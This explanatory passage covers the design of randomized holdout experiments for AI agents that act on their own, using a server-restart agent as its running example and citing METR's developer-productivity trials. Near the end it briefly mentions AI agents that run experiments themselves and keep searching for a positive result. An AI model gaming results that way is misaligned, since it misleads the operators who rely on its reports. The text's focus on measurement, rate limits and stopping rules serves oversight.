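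### When a restart affects other servers

*Interference* occurs when an action on one case changes the outcome of another. For example, restarting a server might push traffic onto other servers in the same pool and make them more likely to fail.

| Share of proposals executed in the pool | Outages per 100 restarted servers | Outages per 100 withheld servers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13 |
| Half | 11 | 14 |
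| All | 12 | |

In a holdout with an even split, restarts appear to prevent three outages per hundred. But executing every proposed restart prevents only one per hundred compared with executing none. The holdout exaggerates the benefit because restarting some servers harms the servers whose restarts were withheld.

The bias can also go the other way. If a faulty server is flooding a shared database with requests, restarting it protects the servers in the holdout too, so the holdout understates the benefit.

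A holdout can miss a delay entirely when both groups share a queue. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which found that AI increased the amount of code while average review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5. Suppose a company executes half of an agent's coding proposals and has people do the other half. Both kinds of change would wait in the same longer queue, so comparing them would not reveal the delay.

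The usual remedy is to assign whole pools of servers to a lane. This leaves fewer independent units, because servers in one pool tend to have trouble at the same time. The number of proposals needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of proposals per pool and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 50 proposals per pool and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Detecting a three-point effect would take about 12,200 proposals instead of 3,540. Detecting the true one-point effect would take about 118,000, which is more than three years' worth for an agent that makes 100 a day.

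Experimenters can also vary the share of cases treated in each cluster. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe this two-level design as typical where people expect interference. In the server example, withheld servers would have 13.2 outages per hundred in pools where the agent restarts 10% of the proposed servers, and 14.8 in pools where it restarts 90%. Without interference, the two rates would be equal.

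If all the servers share one network, the operator has no separate pools to randomize but can switch the agent on or off for the whole fleet, with a new random draw each week. Strict alternation is riskier because it could coincide with another two-week cycle, such as software releases. The analyst should leave out proposals from the first day of each week, which last week's restarts may still affect, and from the last day, whose 24-hour windows run into the next week. Half a year of weekly draws gives only 26 units, however many servers there are.

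### People who work in both lanes

Interference can also occur when the same person decides both treated and held-out cases. In the Wisconsin bail experiment, a single judge saw the algorithm's score only for even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu argue that people prefer to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score only half the time might ignore it or guess what it would be in the other cases. Either response would make the score seem less influential than it would be if the judge always saw it.

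They model three ways an experiment might affect a person's willingness to follow an algorithm. Willingness may rise with the share of cases that come with advice, fall as the number of high-risk warnings grows, or fall as the person sees more mistakes. Suppose an engineer starts to rely on an agent's advice only if it comes with more than 60 percent of alarms. A test on half the alarms would find no effect, even if the advice would be useful once every alarm had it. But if the engineer can check only 20 warnings a day, a test that produces 15 a day would go well and a full launch that produces 30 might not. The test can therefore understate or overstate the value of a full launch, depending on which effect is strongest.

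Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that a case-by-case experiment mixes together. Suppose engineers mishandle 10 percent of alarms before they have ever had advice and 7 percent when they first get it. After six months with it, they accept some bad advice and mishandle 9 percent. If they then lose the advice, they mishandle 13 percent because they are out of practice.

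| Effect | Comparison | Change in mishandled alarms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First-time advice with no advice ever | −3 |
| Habituation | Long-term advice with first-time advice | +2 |
| Global | Long-term advice with no advice ever | −1 |
| Skilling | Advice withdrawn after long use with no advice ever | +3 |

If advice on half the alarms is enough to form these habits, a long experiment that randomizes individual alarms would show an error rate of 9 percent with advice and 13 percent without it. The advice would appear to prevent four errors per hundred, although introducing it prevented only one.

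The same thing can happen with an agent that acts alone, if engineers handle the cases where it withholds action. As their skill declines, the agent looks better by comparison. The inflated figure is still relevant to an operator deciding whether to switch the agent off tomorrow, since these out-of-practice engineers would take over.

Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in people's behavior. They propose randomizing people instead of cases. Some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. The resulting estimates of all four effects are unbiased but less precise. The algorithm must also stay the same throughout the trial, which rules out many agents that developers update every few weeks.

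The size of these biases in practice is unclear. The researchers who first analyzed the Wisconsin data found no evidence that earlier cases affected later decisions, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak. A company with only three engineers gains little from randomizing engineers and may have to accept some bias from their habits.

### Staff who act on withheld proposals

*Leakage* can occur when engineers can read the holdout log, because they may restart some of the withheld servers themselves. If they restart 400 of 1,000, and these restarts work as well as the agent's, the holdout's outage rate falls from 13 to 11.8 percent and the apparent benefit shrinks from 3 points to 1.8. As with the canceled restarts, the correction is to divide, here by 0.6, the share of withheld servers that were not restarted. This recovers the 3 points.

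The correction is less useful if the engineers choose well. If they find the 400 servers that account for the whole benefit, the lanes have equal outage rates, and dividing zero by 0.6 still gives zero. That estimate is correct for the servers whose restart depended on the lane, but it does not mean that restarts never help.

The operator can reduce leakage by hiding withheld proposals from the people on call and logging every restart and who made it. If the baseline includes engineers handling the withheld cases, only restarts prompted by the agent's proposal count as leakage, and hiding the proposals is the only reliable way to prevent them.

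### Last quarter's estimate

An estimate describes the effect of a particular agent on particular servers during the experiment. If a software patch later fixes the memory leak that restarts used to clear, that benefit disappears and the estimate is out of date. A new model may also propose restarts on different servers, which can change the effect even if each restart works as before. At Azure, the better response to one warning changed during the experiment.

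A small permanent holdout can detect such changes, but only if the agent makes enough proposals. With 100 proposals a day, withholding 2 percent gives about 730 withheld cases a year and causes about 22 extra outages if every hundred restarts prevent three. The year's estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. A single month's margin would be about 8.5 points, far too wide to reveal that a three-point benefit had vanished. With 10,000 proposals a day, withholding the same 2 percent would give a weekly margin of less than 2 points. Operators with few proposals would do better to run a larger, temporary holdout after each major update.

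A permanent holdout should not always contain the same servers. A server that goes two years without restarts may accumulate problems that no operator would normally tolerate, which exaggerates the agent's effect. Drawing a new holdout every quarter avoids this and spreads the burden more fairly when the holdout consists of customers.

### Harm that arrives late

A restart might clear a failing disk's symptoms and delay its replacement. Suppose 10 percent of restarted servers have an outage within a day, compared with 13 percent of those whose restart was withheld, but within 30 days the figures are 34 and 30 percent. An operator who stopped counting after a day would keep an agent that causes four additional outages per hundred proposals.

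Researchers have measured delayed harm to learning. Lobentanzer cites a randomized trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5 percent on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5 percent for the others. Code may show a similar pattern. *Is AI making you a worse developer?*, a newsletter article from Strategize Your Career, describes a Carnegie Mellon study that compared 807 software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar ones. The adopters produced three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the speedup did not last and their code became 41 percent more complex. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the projects chose to adopt the tool.

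A longer outcome window fixes this, but only if the operator keeps withholding the restarts until the window closes. If the operator executes all the withheld restarts after 24 hours, the 30-day figures compare restarting now with restarting a day later. Both groups would then have the same hidden disk problems, so the comparison could show no harm.

### Disasters that have not happened yet

Suppose an agent has executed 3,000 restarts and none has caused a disaster, such as destroying a customer's data. If the true chance per restart is p, the chance of seeing no disaster is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

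p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The clean record is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a disaster rate as high as one in 1,000 restarts. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 restarts a day would cause about 36 disasters a year. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of actions without a disaster.

A holdout big enough to measure the average effect is too small to rule out catastrophes. The even split that needed 3,540 proposals would execute 1,770 of them, and even if none caused a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 590. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 executed actions without a catastrophe, or eight years at 100 a day.

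This uncertainty can outweigh a well-measured benefit. If a thousand restarts prevent 30 outages but could also cause one disaster, the agent is clearly worthwhile only if a disaster does less harm than 30 outages, and destroying a customer's data would probably do more.

Even the 1 in 1,000 limit assumes that future restarts resemble past ones and that disasters happen independently. Three thousand restarts in a quiet month provide little evidence about a holiday sale, when the remaining servers may not handle the extra traffic. A faulty update could make every restart destructive on the same afternoon.

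Operators need other protection against rare harm. They can limit how many servers the agent may restart in an hour, deny it access to customer data, and test dangerous conditions in a copy of the system. Limits are particularly useful for irreversible actions because they reduce the damage even if nobody has estimated p correctly.

### When people refuse to be held out

A holdout also needs people willing to go without the thing being tested. METR, which evaluates AI systems, lost many of those people between two experiments.

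Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24 percent, but it increased their time by 19 percent, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20 percent.

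A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). AI tools had probably improved, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) treats the new data as only very weak evidence of how much.

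The main reason is that more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who took part were choosier about their tasks. In the surveys METR (2026) describes, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed.

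Excluding a task before random assignment leaves a fair comparison of the remaining tasks, but those are probably the ones where AI helps least. Dropping a task after assignment is worse because it makes the remaining tasks in the two groups different. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the slowest of these tasks go unfinished, working without AI looks faster than it is. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the time saved. It also says that developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long a task took.

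METR considered several new designs, including running shorter and better-paid experiments, assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, and giving everyone the same task. The last design stops developers from choosing tasks, but they can still refuse to participate.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, gives METR's newest estimate. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

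Nobody had to work without an AI model. But the baseline is now an older model, so the 1.8 can't be compared with the earlier 19 percent slowdown. The study is also a single-task pilot, reported in a research note that METR describes as unpolished. Results on fixed tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Lobentanzer describes an earlier trial in which developers wrote the same small web server, and those with AI finished 56 percent faster.

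Other substitutes for a holdout don't require withholding any actions. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers how much additional value AI helped them create. Both methods rely on a person or a model to guess the missing outcome, and the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust such guesses.

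People are still reluctant to give up AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. A manager proposing a three-month holdout there can expect resistance, whether or not the agents are worth that much.

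### When withholding is defensible

Withholding an action is defensible if nobody knows whether it helps and the outcome without it would be acceptable. A restart that might prevent a short outage on a shopping site usually meets both conditions. The operator shouldn't withhold a restart of the server that routes emergency calls, because a delay could kill someone. The operator also shouldn't withhold a refund that a customer is legally owed.

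Some actions become acceptable to withhold if something better than nothing replaces them. A holdout that leaves customers' complaints unanswered is hard to justify, but one that passes them to a human within the hour may do customers little harm.

Letting an untested agent act on everyone is an experiment without a control group, so the objection that a holdout treats people as test subjects applies to full deployment too. At 100 restarts a day, an agent that causes one extra outage per hundred restarts will cause 365 a year, and the operator may never find out. The 10 percent holdout described earlier would allow about 32 extra outages in total if the agent works as hoped. Azure's old rule for cache errors kept interrupting customers unnecessarily until a randomized experiment tested an alternative.

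In 2019, Meyer and colleagues reported that people often disapproved of an experiment comparing two policies, even when they approved of giving either policy to everyone. If either policy is acceptable for everyone, it is hard to see why assigning the two at random would be wrong, except that people have not consented. But companies usually don't get consent when they give everyone the same untested policy either.

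The argument depends on real uncertainty, which an experiment is supposed to reduce. Once the evidence clearly favors executing the actions, the operator knows that customers in the holdout are getting the worse option. A permanent holdout then needs a separate justification, such as a serious chance that the effect will change, and the loss to those customers should be small enough that the operator would be comfortable explaining it to them.

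### When to stop

The operator should therefore decide before the experiment what evidence will end it. A fixed end date avoids the false alarms from daily checks, but it could leave a harmful agent running for months.

Software companies face the same problem when they release new code. Lindon, who works at Netflix, describes canary tests, in which a small random subset of devices gets an update first and the company withdraws it if performance gets worse. These tests use *anytime-valid* methods, which keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often someone checks the results.

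A simple version for the server agent is a running score that starts at 1. The operator multiplies it by 1.2 for each outage in the live lane and by 0.8 for each one in the holdout lane. If the lanes are the same size and restarts have no effect, each outage is equally likely to come from either lane. If restarts do no harm on average, the score isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. After 44 outages in the live lane and 22 in the holdout lane, the score is about 22, so the operator can stop the agent immediately.

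A second score, with the multipliers reversed, can show when restarts are clearly beneficial and withholding should end. Lindon also recommends stopping for futility, when the experiment is unlikely to find anything useful. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the effect, as in Narya's experiments. An operator who monitors hundreds of measures also needs to correct for the greater chance of a false alarm.

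Lindon calls formal statistical guarantees the only protection available when AI agents run experiments themselves and keep searching for a positive result. These guarantees protect against being misled by chance, but if the lanes leak or interfere with each other, even a statistically valid test gives the wrong answer. After a single disaster, such as a destroyed database, the operator should stop the live lane and investigate without waiting for statistical evidence.

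### Urgent cases

Many operators will want to execute urgent proposals without randomly assigning them. This is often right, but it limits the experiment to non-urgent proposals. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are urgent and the gateway splits the other 900 evenly between execution and holdout, the experiment can estimate the effect of acting only for those 900.

| Proposals | Number | Outages | Outage rate |
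|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, always executed | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Other, executed | 450 | 27 | 6% |
| Other, withheld | 450 | 36 | 8% |

Among non-urgent proposals, restarts prevented two outages per hundred. An analyst who added the urgent cases to the live lane would compare 67 outages in 550 (12.2 percent) with the holdout's 8 percent and wrongly conclude that restarts cause outages.

Excluding the urgent cases makes the comparison fair, but it leaves the average effect over all 1,000 proposals uncertain. Without restarts, anywhere from none to all of the 100 urgent servers might have failed. The overall effect could therefore range from 7.8 fewer outages per hundred proposals to 2.2 more, even before allowing for sampling error. The urgent cases may be the main reason for having the agent, so although the operator can say that restarts helped in the ordinary cases, they can't say that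 the agent helps overall.

The exemption rule should use information recorded before the draw, and the gateway should log every exempt proposal. If engineers can declare any server urgent, they will probably exempt the ones they most want restarted, as METR's developers did with their tasks. A fixed rule, such as exempting every server with a predicted risk of at least 0.9, prevents this. It also lets the analyst compare servers just above and below the threshold, which gives some evidence about the least urgent exempt cases.
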